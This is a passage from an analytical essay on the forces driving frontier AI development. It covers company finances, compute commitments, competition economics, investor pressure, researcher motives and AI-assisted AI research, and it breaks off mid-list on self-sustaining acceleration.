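The strongest objection to the revenue argument is that a company could stop training new models, keep selling its existing ones and save the money it spends on research. Executives at both companies have described something close to this. Altman told reporters in August 2025 that OpenAI made a profit on running its models and would be very profitable if it didn't have to pay for training.

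That same month, Amodei explained Anthropic's losses to Stripe's co-founder John Collison with invented round numbers. In his example, a company spends $100 million training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. In 2024 it spends $1 billion training a second model, which earns $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 it spends $10 billion training a third. Each finished model earns twice what it cost, but the company loses $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025. If it trained no third model, it would make a $2 billion profit in 2025.

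Anthropic's accounts now support the idea that its existing models are profitable. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* separates the cost of serving customers from the company's other compute spending, though some of the split is the outlet's own estimate.

| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion |
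| Serving customers | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion (estimate) |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion (estimate) |

Research and internal use took about two-thirds of the compute. After serving costs, marketing and payments to sales partners, Anthropic kept an estimated 66% of its revenue, or about $10.8 billion in six months. Research, salaries and overheads cost slightly more than that, so the company made an operating loss of $693 million, whereas without research it would have made an operating profit of billions of dollars.

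The evidence for OpenAI is thinner. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $2 billion on running models for users, a similar split. OpenAI's revenue and operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 imply total costs of about $20.9 billion. Altman's claim would hold for that quarter if research made up more than 52% of those costs. That is plausible, but the reported totals aren't enough to confirm it.

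If Anthropic stopped training new models, it could also use the freed chips to serve customers. Anthropic reported that customers wanted more compute than it had, and it spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter. In the first half of the year, each dollar spent on serving brought in nearly $7 of revenue. Extra capacity would probably earn less per dollar, because Anthropic might have to cut prices to fill it. Still, the company is giving up sales now to train models that might earn more later.

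Its reasons for doing so are harder to tell, but one is competition. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI take over the work of improving AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. That suggests Anthropic doesn't think it could rely on its current models for long. But companies use listing documents to warn investors about almost everything that could go wrong, so the warning doesn't show how much competition affects its research budget.

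Anthropic also isn't legally required to maximize profit. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation and must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. They could keep training at a loss because they think the research matters, or slow down and accept lower profits, and revenue wouldn't have decided the pace in either case.

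### One more model, with and without a competitor

To see how a competitor changes the choice, suppose a company earns $30 billion a year from its current model after serving costs. A new model would cost $20 billion to develop and would sell for two years. If the company has no competitor, the new model raises its yearly profit before research costs to $45 billion.

If a competitor is about to release a better model, the company would earn only $10 billion a year with its old model, but $35 billion a year with a new one. The figures are invented, and the example ignores discounting and training time.

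| | No competitor | Competitor with a better model |
|---|---|---|
| Two years' profit if the company stops training | $60 billion | $20 billion |
| Two years' profit if it trains, after research costs | $70 billion | $50 billion |
| Gain from training | $10 billion | $30 billion |

The competitor reduces the company's profit whether or not it trains a new model, but triples its gain from training. Most of that increase comes from the fall in the old model's profit, because the company can no longer count on $60 billion if it stops training.

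In this example, the company trains the new model whether or not it has a competitor. If the new model brought in $7 billion a year less, a company with no competitor would be $4 billion worse off training it than stopping, while a company with a competitor would still be $16 billion better off. A company without competitors would therefore keep training new models only if each one added a lot to its profit.

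A competitor also makes delay more expensive. Each year without the new model costs the company $15 billion if it is alone and $25 billion if it has a competitor. A sole supplier might therefore still train every model but take longer over each one, to test it more or wait for cheaper chips.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much a new model would need to earn. The company spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter. If two-thirds of that went on research and internal use, as in the first half, a year of such spending would come to about $26 billion. At 66 cents of profit per dollar of sales, Anthropic would need about $40 billion of extra revenue to recover that cost within a year. That is half its October revenue run rate, but the run rate rose by $10 billion in October alone.

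A sole supplier with growth like that would probably keep training new models, though how long would depend on how much of the growth came from better models. Businesses that have only begun to use AI would spend more on the existing models for some time even if no company trained another. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is close to saturation. If so, a sole supplier would have less to gain from the next model, and research could slow even though revenue stayed high.

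If Chinese companies stopped, American companies would be much closer to the second column of the table than the first, because they would still compete with each other. Even if only one American company remained, it would face some competition from Chinese models that people had already downloaded. But those models would no longer improve, so the company could permanently keep a lead of several months without training anything new.

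### Arrow's replacement effect

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why a monopolist may gain less from an invention than a newcomer. The monopolist already earns a profit that the invention partly replaces. Economists call this the replacement effect. In the example above, the sole supplier's new model earns $45 billion a year, but the old one would have earned $30 billion, so the gain is only $15 billion. A newcomer that could take the whole market with the same model would gain $45 billion.

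Arrow's argument assumes no newcomer can take the monopolist's market. In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed that a monopolist facing a possible newcomer may have more reason to invent than the newcomer. If the newcomer gets in, the two companies share the market and competition pushes prices down, so the monopolist loses more than the newcomer gains. An AI company that had outlasted all its rivals might keep researching quickly if it thought a new rival could still appear.

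A different reply is that a monopolist may innovate quickly if it sells goods that last. Someone who buys a computer processor can use it for years without paying the manufacturer again. Once most people own one, the manufacturer has to compete with the processors it has already sold, so it must make a better one to sell to those customers again.

This reply doesn't fit AI subscriptions well. Subscribers pay every month for the same model, so the seller can keep earning from them without improving it. A better model can still attract new subscribers or persuade existing ones to buy a more expensive plan. OpenAI could gain many more subscribers this way, because only about 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it. But if a better model only leads subscribers to use it more at the same fixed price, the seller's costs rise and its revenue doesn't.

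Pay-per-use sales can also bring in repeat payments without a better model. However, a better model can do work that the old one couldn't, and revenue from that work doesn't replace existing sales. If a bank uses an old model to write short programs and a new one to maintain its entire payments system, most of the revenue from the new model is extra. Arrow's effect is therefore weaker for pay-per-use sales while customers are still finding new work for AI, and it grows stronger once models can do most of what customers want.

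Arrow's effect also favors some kinds of research over others. A sole supplier would still want models that are cheaper to run, because it could keep the savings. Anthropic recently lowered prices and improved efficiency, and it reports that Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. A company without competitors might keep spending heavily on efficiency while improving its most capable models more slowly.

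### Intel with and without a strong AMD

Intel and AMD have sold nearly all the main processors in Windows computers for decades, so economists have used them to study how having one serious competitor affects a leader's innovation. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon estimated that processors would have improved 4.2% faster without AMD.

Goettler and Gordon built a model in which consumers decide each quarter whether to buy a new processor or keep the old one, knowing that better and cheaper ones are coming. Intel and AMD take those decisions into account when they set prices and research spending. More research gives a firm a better chance of moving up one step in quality, and a firm that is behind gets more progress from each dollar because catching up is easier than leading. Their quarterly data from 1993 to 2004 covered processor prices,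 performance, market shares, production costs, research spending and the quality of the processors people already owned.

Goettler and Gordon then searched for values that made the simulated industry behave like the real one, removed AMD and ran the simulation again. Without AMD, Intel could charge more for each improvement, so it earned more from successful research. It also had to keep persuading people to replace processors that still worked. Buyers lost about $12 billion a year from the higher prices, even though their processors improved slightly faster.

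The finding weakens the assumption that losing a competitor always slows the leader down. An American AI company might raise its prices if Chinese developers stopped offering cheap alternatives, and spend some of the extra money on research. But nobody observed Intel without AMD, so the 4.2% depends on Goettler and Gordon's model of how buyers and firms behave, and especially on processors lasting for years, which makes Intel compete with its own past sales. A seller of AI subscriptions doesn't face that competition in the same way, so it would have less reason to innovate as a monopolist than Intel would.

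Intel's record after 2006 seems at first to contradict the estimate. In July 2006 Intel launched its Core 2 processors, which put it well ahead of AMD, and AMD didn't compete strongly in desktop processors again until it released Ryzen in March 2017. Intel kept up a fast schedule for about five years, alternating between new manufacturing processes and new processor designs. After 2011 its improvements became smaller. One new manufacturing process arrived about a year late, in 2014, and the next slipped from 2016 to 2019.

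Intel also sold mainstream desktop processors with no more than four cores, the units that do the calculating, for about a decade. In 2017 AMD offered eight, and Intel released a mainstream processor with six about seven months later. The timing suggests that the lack of a strong competitor had affected what Intel sold. Intel had sold a six-core desktop processor in its most expensive range since 2010, so it had developed a better product but kept it out of the mainstream market.

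Intel's research budget doesn't look like that of a company collecting profit from old products. According to its annual reports, research and development spending rose from $5.9 billion in 2006 to $12.7 billion in 2016, or from about 17% of revenue to 21%. There are several other explanations for the slower progress:

- Physical limits had made faster processors harder to build. By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer raise clock speeds much without the chips overheating.
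- Intel's delayed 2016 process was technically ambitious. The company tried to fit far more transistors into the same area without the newer lithography machines that its competitors later used, and it struggled to make enough working chips. A company that was merely relaxing would probably have picked an easier target.
- Demand had changed. Sales of personal computers peaked in 2011 as people bought phones, and Intel put more of its research into phone chips, servers and battery life, which desktop performance tests hardly measure.

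The timing is also inconclusive. If losing a strong competitor were enough to slow Intel, its progress should have slowed soon after 2006. But Intel's gains began to shrink just as AMD fell further behind with a disappointing new design in 2011. AMD also never left the market, so this history is evidence about a rival that falls behind, not one that disappears, as in Goettler and Gordon's simulation.

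The delay in selling six-core processors may be the most useful part of the record for AI. It suggests that a leader with a weak rival may hold back better products before it cuts research. An AI company that did the same would release models less often while continuing to improve its models internally.

### Competition and innovation across industries

A single industry can't show whether Intel was typical. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and co-authors compared 17 British industries, using data on 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by the companies' American patents, giving more weight to frequently cited ones, and treated lower profit margins as a sign of more competition in an industry.

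Innovation was highest in industries with a moderate amount of competition, forming an upside-down U on a graph. Because innovation can itself change profits, Aghion and co-authors also used government policy changes, such as privatisations and the European single market, to isolate the effect of competition, and found the same pattern.

They explained it by how close the companies in an industry are to each other. When two companies are level, tougher competition cuts their profits, so both innovate more to get ahead and escape it. When one company is far ahead, tougher competition reduces what the follower would earn by catching up, so the follower may give up. When there is little competition, most industries have level companies, and more competition makes them innovate more. When there is a lot of competition, more industries have a clear leader and a discouraged follower.

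In their model, the leader has no reason to go further. A follower can always copy the technology one step behind the leader's, so another step forward leaves the gap and the leader's profit unchanged. AI followers also copy, through distillation, but a better AI model can bring in new work even if the gap stays the same. Their model leaves out the revenue from that work, which gives an AI leader a reason to continue.

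Later evidence for the curve is mixed. Aamir Hashmi's 2013 *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data instead of an upside-down U. Placing AI companies on the curve would also be hard. Anthropic kept about 85% of its revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, which looks like weak competition, but its operating margin in the third quarter was about −3%, and OpenAI's was about −109%.

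OpenAI and Anthropic are close enough that one weak model can shift sales between them within a quarter, so each has a strong reason to get ahead of the other. If one stopped, the other would lose more of its commercial reason to hurry than if a Chinese laboratory seven months behind stopped.

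## Investors and spending already committed

Even if every Chinese laboratory closed, an American company that wanted to slow down would still have to pay for the chips and data centres it ordered when it expected to grow quickly. Investors pay high prices for AI companies because they expect revenue to multiply, and the companies need better models to achieve that. Suppliers take years to build the compute for those models, so the companies sign contracts long before they know how much customers will spend.

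### From OpenAI's valuation to its compute bill

OpenAI's latest financing values the company at $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its annualised revenue of about $50 billion. Even if investors still paid 25 times yearly profit once OpenAI had matured, it would need $50 billion of profit a year to justify that price, as much as its entire current revenue. OpenAI loses money today, so anyone who invests at this price is betting that it will become several times larger.

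To grow that much, OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times. Spread evenly over 2027 to 2030, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times current revenue. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September 2026 and has been raising another $20 billion. Even if it could spend all of that and all its revenue on compute, revenue would have to grow by about 50% a year, to roughly $250 billion in 2030, to pay for the commitment. Covering salaries and other costs would require faster growth, though OpenAI could reduce the growth it needs by borrowing or selling shares.

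OpenAI can raise new money on good terms only while investors expect that growth. When the press reported in early December that OpenAI's revenue had stalled after the weak launch of GPT-6.2, shares in SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, fell 7.1% in a day, according to UA.News' *Виторг OpenAI майже на 20% відстав від внутрішнього прогнозу*. If OpenAI held back a better model, its revenue would probably stall too, unless its competitors also held back theirs.

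Anthropic's investors are also counting on growth. Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on its share offering, projected that revenue would rise from about $52 billion in 2026 to more than $600 billion in 2030, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Launches $100 Billion IPO Worth $1.4 Trillion… Or $1.0 Trillion* (2026). Goldman expected operating losses to peak at about $40 billion in 2027, and expected 2030 to be the first full year in which the company took in more cash than it spent. Goldman earns fees from selling the shares, so it has a reason to be optimistic. But Anthropic's own prospectus also ties growth to better models, warning that success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable ones, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports.

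### The two share offerings

Anthropic went public in mid-November 2026. It had expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 (Anthropic, 2026), but the final price was $83. dpa-AFX's *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht* puts the money raised at just over $107 billion, while Hindustan Times gives $81 billion. The difference matches a separate $26 billion sale of shares to Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other business partners. The shares briefly fell below $83, then climbed to about $121 by early December, valuing Anthropic at around $1.6 trillion.

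OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing when investors valued it at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Altman no longer plans to list the company in 2026, but it could list in 2027. In November OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion privately, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic eyes $1.4 tril. IPO valuation* (2026). By early December it had lowered the amount to $20 billion and its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

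### What the companies can still cancel

Anthropic's prospectus lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Some payments run to 2045. Anthropic's customers have committed to far less. In June, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026).

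Some of the contracts are much easier to leave than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments to three cloud companies, and Mint's *Explained* describes the Amazon contract in more detail. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes the SpaceX terms from SpaceX's prospectus. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* covers arrangements with no fixed amount, which are not part of the $900.9 billion.

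| Anthropic's supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Owes it whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion through April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Owes it whether or not it uses the capacity |
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice |
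| Arrangements without a fixed amount | An estimated $150–175 billion | Has not committed to a fixed sum |

If Anthropic buys less from Amazon than it promised, it has to pay the difference. But it pays the three cloud companies only as they deliver capacity, so a late data centre delays payment. A large share of its total commitments is probably binding. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic couldn't cancel about 80% of an earlier $518 billion total, or had to pay it regardless of use.

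These contracts commit Anthropic to buying compute but not to using it for frontier research, because it could still move chips from research to serving customers. But if customers don't want the extra capacity, leaving the chips idle saves Anthropic very little, which makes training another model relatively cheap. In the earlier example, a company without competitors gained $10 billion by training a model that cost $20 billion. If $15 billion of that cost was for compute it had to pay for anyway and couldn't otherwise use or resell, its gain from training would be $25 billion.

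Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion, but it releases each $5 billion only when Anthropic reaches a set amount of computing capacity, which gives Anthropic another reason to expand. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all own part of Anthropic and also sell it compute or chips, so they profit from its spending as suppliers as well as shareholders.

Anthropic could afford a slow year. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the offering. Together with the new money, that would cover the next year's commitments about three times over. But Anthropic couldn't stay at its present size until 2030, because roughly half of the $900.9 billion in commitments falls due by then, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

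The large technology companies have made similar promises. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that hadn't started. The companies can more easily cut spending they have planned but not yet turned into orders, which probably includes much of what they intend to spend in the late 2020s.

Long contracts reduce the drop in effort that Richardson's equation predicts when a rival stops. An American company might sign a 10-year contract out of fear of China, but once it has signed, the payments continue whatever China does, so they belong to the equation's autonomous term.

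### Spending and China's position

If American spending depended on how close China was, it should have grown more slowly when China was far behind. The table compares the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft with the estimated lag of the best Chinese models. The 2023 and 2025 totals come from the companies' financial reports. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the companies' guidance for 2026 and reports that they spent 84% as much in the third quarter as in all of 2024, which implies about $250 billion for 2024.

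| Year | Capital expenditure | Growth | China's estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $155 billion | | No Chinese model had matched GPT-4 |
| 2024 | About $250 billion | 61% | 14 months in May |
| 2025 | About $410 billion | 64% | 6–10 months for most of the year |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion (guidance) | About 78% | 4–7 months in July |
| 2027 | About $1 trillion or more (forecasts) | At least 35% | |

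Amazon and Alphabet have told investors that they will spend considerably more in 2027, without giving a figure. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. Bank of America estimates up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, though that figure may include other companies. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, up from $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

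The four companies increased their spending by 61% in the year when China was furthest behind, so a large American lead didn't make them cut back. Spending grew faster in 2026, when China was closer, which would fit a reaction to China. But AI revenue also grew quickly that year, and a handful of annual totals isn't enough to separate the two causes. Much of the spending also pays for ordinary cloud services and running existing models, so it is a rough measure of frontier research.

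### After DeepSeek

January 2025 is a sharper test, because Americans' beliefs about China's position changed within days. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. It had claimed a training cost of about $6 million, which covered only the final training run of the model R1 was built on. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history, according to 80,000 Hours.

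The investors who sold Nvidia stock seem to have thought that American companies would need fewer chips, since DeepSeek had apparently managed with so few. If they had expected the United States to respond to a stronger rival by spending more, they would have had a reason to buy the stock.

The technology companies reported their earnings over the next ten days. On Microsoft's call, Satya Nadella said DeepSeek had made real innovations and argued that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Andy Jassy of Amazon made similar arguments. Zuckerberg thought it was too early to know what DeepSeek meant for Meta's spending. He brought up national rivalry, but as a reason the world's standard free model should be American.

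Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon did not cut their spending plans after Nvidia's shares fell. Microsoft had already announced $80 billion for the fiscal year ending in June 2025, and Meta had announced $60–65 billion three days before the fall. Alphabet announced about $75 billion after it, and Amazon about $100 billion. These plans totaled roughly $320 billion, and the four companies spent over a quarter more than that in 2025.

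The technology companies' spending rose sharply after DeepSeek, but it had been rising almost as fast before. The perceived lead shrank by about a year, while annual growth in spending went from 61% to 64%. That is weak evidence that the companies reacted to China. They could still have reacted, because DeepSeek also gave them a reason to buy fewer chips, which may have partly offset any increase. The reaction could also have come later. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. If the technology companies plan on a similar schedule, orders they placed in alarm in early 2025 would show up in 2026, when spending grew fastest.

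### The reasons executives give

When executives explain their spending to investors, they mostly talk about customers. Jassy called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" in October 2026 and predicted that Amazon's cloud business would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He added that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that the opportunity wouldn't last that long.

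Executives have also said they fear investing too little. Pichai told analysts in July 2024 that underinvesting was a much greater risk for Alphabet than overinvesting, because it could use spare data centres for other work. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said he would rather misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars than be late to superintelligence. His fear depends on a competitor getting there first, but any of the other American laboratories would be enough to cause it.

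Anthropic discusses competitors more explicitly in its prospectus, warning that they could gain an advantage by developing models faster and that it must compete for compute with much richer technology companies that build their own models. If a company waits to order chips, another may reserve them first. American export rules keep Chinese laboratories from buying the most advanced chips directly, so the other bidders are mostly American.

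No one seems to have published a count of how often executives cite China on earnings calls, as opposed to customers or American competitors. Fitzgerald counted mentions of superintelligence and found none from Amazon or Alphabet in the third quarter of 2026. Even a full count would need careful interpretation, because executives choose their reasons to suit the audience. Investors want to hear about profit, whereas OpenAI was addressing the White House when it wrote at length about China.

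*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the contest as a race for market share and investors' money. Karpf believes Amodei is sincerely worried about AI, but points out that he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing. This is fair, though Amodei could answer that a company without money would have no influence over the industry's pace.

### When investors want less spending

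Investors can slow AI development as well as speed it up. In February 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Meta lowered its planned capital expenditure for the year from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion, and its shares rose 23% the next day. Meta announced a $40 billion share buyback at the same time, so the cut wasn't the only good news, but its shareholders didn't seem to think the company had to spend as much as it had planned.

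Many investors felt the same way in late 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft lost almost $900 billion of market value after reporting their third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua, citing the Financial Times. Alphabet fell the most, by 13%, partly because growth in its search business slowed. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more cash than they brought in during the quarter. Only Microsoft still brought in more than it spent, and its shares barely moved.

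PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that in Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020, and 52% expected at least one large AI data-centre company to announce a cut within six months. Chinese laboratories had neither stopped nor fallen far behind at the time. The fund managers were worried about whether the spending would pay off, and having a Chinese laboratory a few months behind does not ease that worry.

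So far the companies have mostly ignored investors. Spending guidance for 2026 fell slightly in October because Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion after outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Shareholders can't easily vote for restraint, because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and the founders control most of them at Alphabet and, on most matters, at Anthropic. Investors' real power is to refuse new money, and it is growing as the companies use up their own cash. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24.

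OpenAI's smaller funding round shows that investors are already using this power, but Anthropic sold shares at a higher price than it had asked for weeks earlier. Investors seem to be moving money towards the companies they expect to profit, which could slow OpenAI without slowing frontier AI development. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget.

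Investors would not necessarily ask for restraint if Chinese developers stopped. American companies could charge more, as Intel did in the simulation without AMD, and their spending would look safer. They could also get more chips. 80,000 Hours points out that someone else, usually an American customer, buys any chip that doesn't go to China, and Amazon expects to be short of computing power through 2027.

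## Scientific momentum

Many AI researchers would want to carry on even without a rival to beat, customers to serve or investors to repay. People who say AI has "scientific momentum" often mean this enthusiasm. They may also mean that published knowledge makes AI cheaper to build each year, or that AI systems now speed up AI research. All three could continue without a rival, but none provides the money to build data centres.

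### What researchers want

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led work on the first atomic bomb, made the best-known statement of scientific enthusiasm in 1954. He was testifying at a US Atomic Energy Commission hearing on his security clearance, which the commission then revoked, as FAS's *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* recounts. He said, "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," and added that people argue about what to do with it only once it works.

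In 1949, Oppenheimer and other government advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds and partly because nobody had a workable design. He stopped objecting after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found an elegant one in 1951. But President Truman had already ordered work on the bomb in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, so the design was not the reason the programme was started or funded.

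Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, gave a similar answer in 2015 when asked why he worked on AI if he expected governments to misuse it. He replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", The New Yorker reported. In 2023 he told The New York Times that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. That excuse is a personal version of race framing, and it would not have applied if every rival had stopped, but his curiosity would still have given him a reason to continue.

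Others want AI to help people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This motive doesn't depend on China, and if Amodei is right, delay would mean more deaths. Yet in the same essay he asks the industry to slow down, and AI company employees have signed an open letter in favour of pacing. Amodei argues that researchers can now learn a lot about safety by studying existing models, which wasn't true of the weaker models of 2023. Curious people would therefore still have plenty to study if companies trained new models more slowly.

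The desire for status is harder to document because few people admit to it. In 2017 two of OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, asked Altman in an email why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motivation, which suggests they suspected other motives but doesn't prove he had them. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that the researchers he was recruiting wanted as few people as possible reporting to them and as many chips as possible. Someone who wants to make a famous discovery has a reason to hurry even if their only competitor is a colleague.

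### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s and held back. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared the experiments could create bacteria that resisted antibiotics, produced toxins or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses. By most accounts scientists complied, although many were eager to use the new technique.

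The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the lab, and the most dangerous experiments remained on hold. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and loosened them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

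So scientists can restrain their curiosity, at least for a few months and when they expect to resume. But Berg and his colleagues had an easier task than anyone who wants to slow AI. They asked biologists to delay a few kinds of experiment, and the biologists could do other work in the meantime. Public agencies paid for much of the research and could withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules. There was also almost no industry to object, since Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique commercially, started only in 1976.

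### How quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper

Even if some researchers hold back, others can use what the field has already learned. Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, a gain known as algorithmic progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the compute needed to match GPT-2's performance in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year.

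Estimates for recent models vary widely. Cunningham and his co-authors collect figures from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), Ho and colleagues (2024), Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and Anson Ho (2026). To see how much the differences matter, suppose a company spends $100 million on compute to train a model today. The last column of the table shows what an equally capable model would cost in three years if the price of compute stayed the same.

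| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | $30 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, frontier models | 2.5 times | $6.4 million |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3 times | $3.7 million |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All stages of training | 3.5 times | $2.3 million |
| Anson Ho | All stages of training | 10 times | $100,000 |

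The highest cost estimate is about 300 times the lowest, partly because the estimates cover different things and partly because companies have published little about the compute they have used since 2024.

Even at the slower rates, many more organisations would be able to build today's models within a few years, and sooner if followers also learn from the leader's products. At Ho and colleagues' rate, a rival that resumed after a three-year stop could also rebuild its old best model with a 27th of the original compute, provided other researchers had published their methods. A leader might therefore hesitate to treat a rival's stop as permanent.

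But the frontier would have advanced by then. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.5-fold annual growth, a frontier training run in three years would use about 90 times as much compute as one today. Falling costs help others match existing capabilities, but someone still has to pay for the larger runs that produce new ones.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

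AI systems could make progress less dependent on researchers' motives by doing more of the research themselves. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but didn't operate fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

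Anthropic produced these ratings with its own model, Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator judged how automated each one was. The 26% counts only work above a certain level of automation, so a modest improvement on many tasks just below that level could raise it sharply. It doesn't mean research has become 26% faster.

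The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

In November OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish delegated tasks without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the results:

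| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The tasks also changed between March and October, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. In June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Running time is a poor measure of quality, though, and researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce important ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra.

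The best outside evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on clearly defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. This supports Amodei's claim that AI has sped up its own development since the summer, but METR didn't run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most useful. The gains also may not carry over to research without clear goals.

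Work that AI can't speed up limits the overall gain. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before. At Anthropic, human code review had already become the constraint by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI that helps build better AI could produce faster and faster progress. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the effect is strong enough to keep progress accelerating when the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires three numbers to multiply to more than 1:

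- The gain in algorithmic efficiency for a given increase in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
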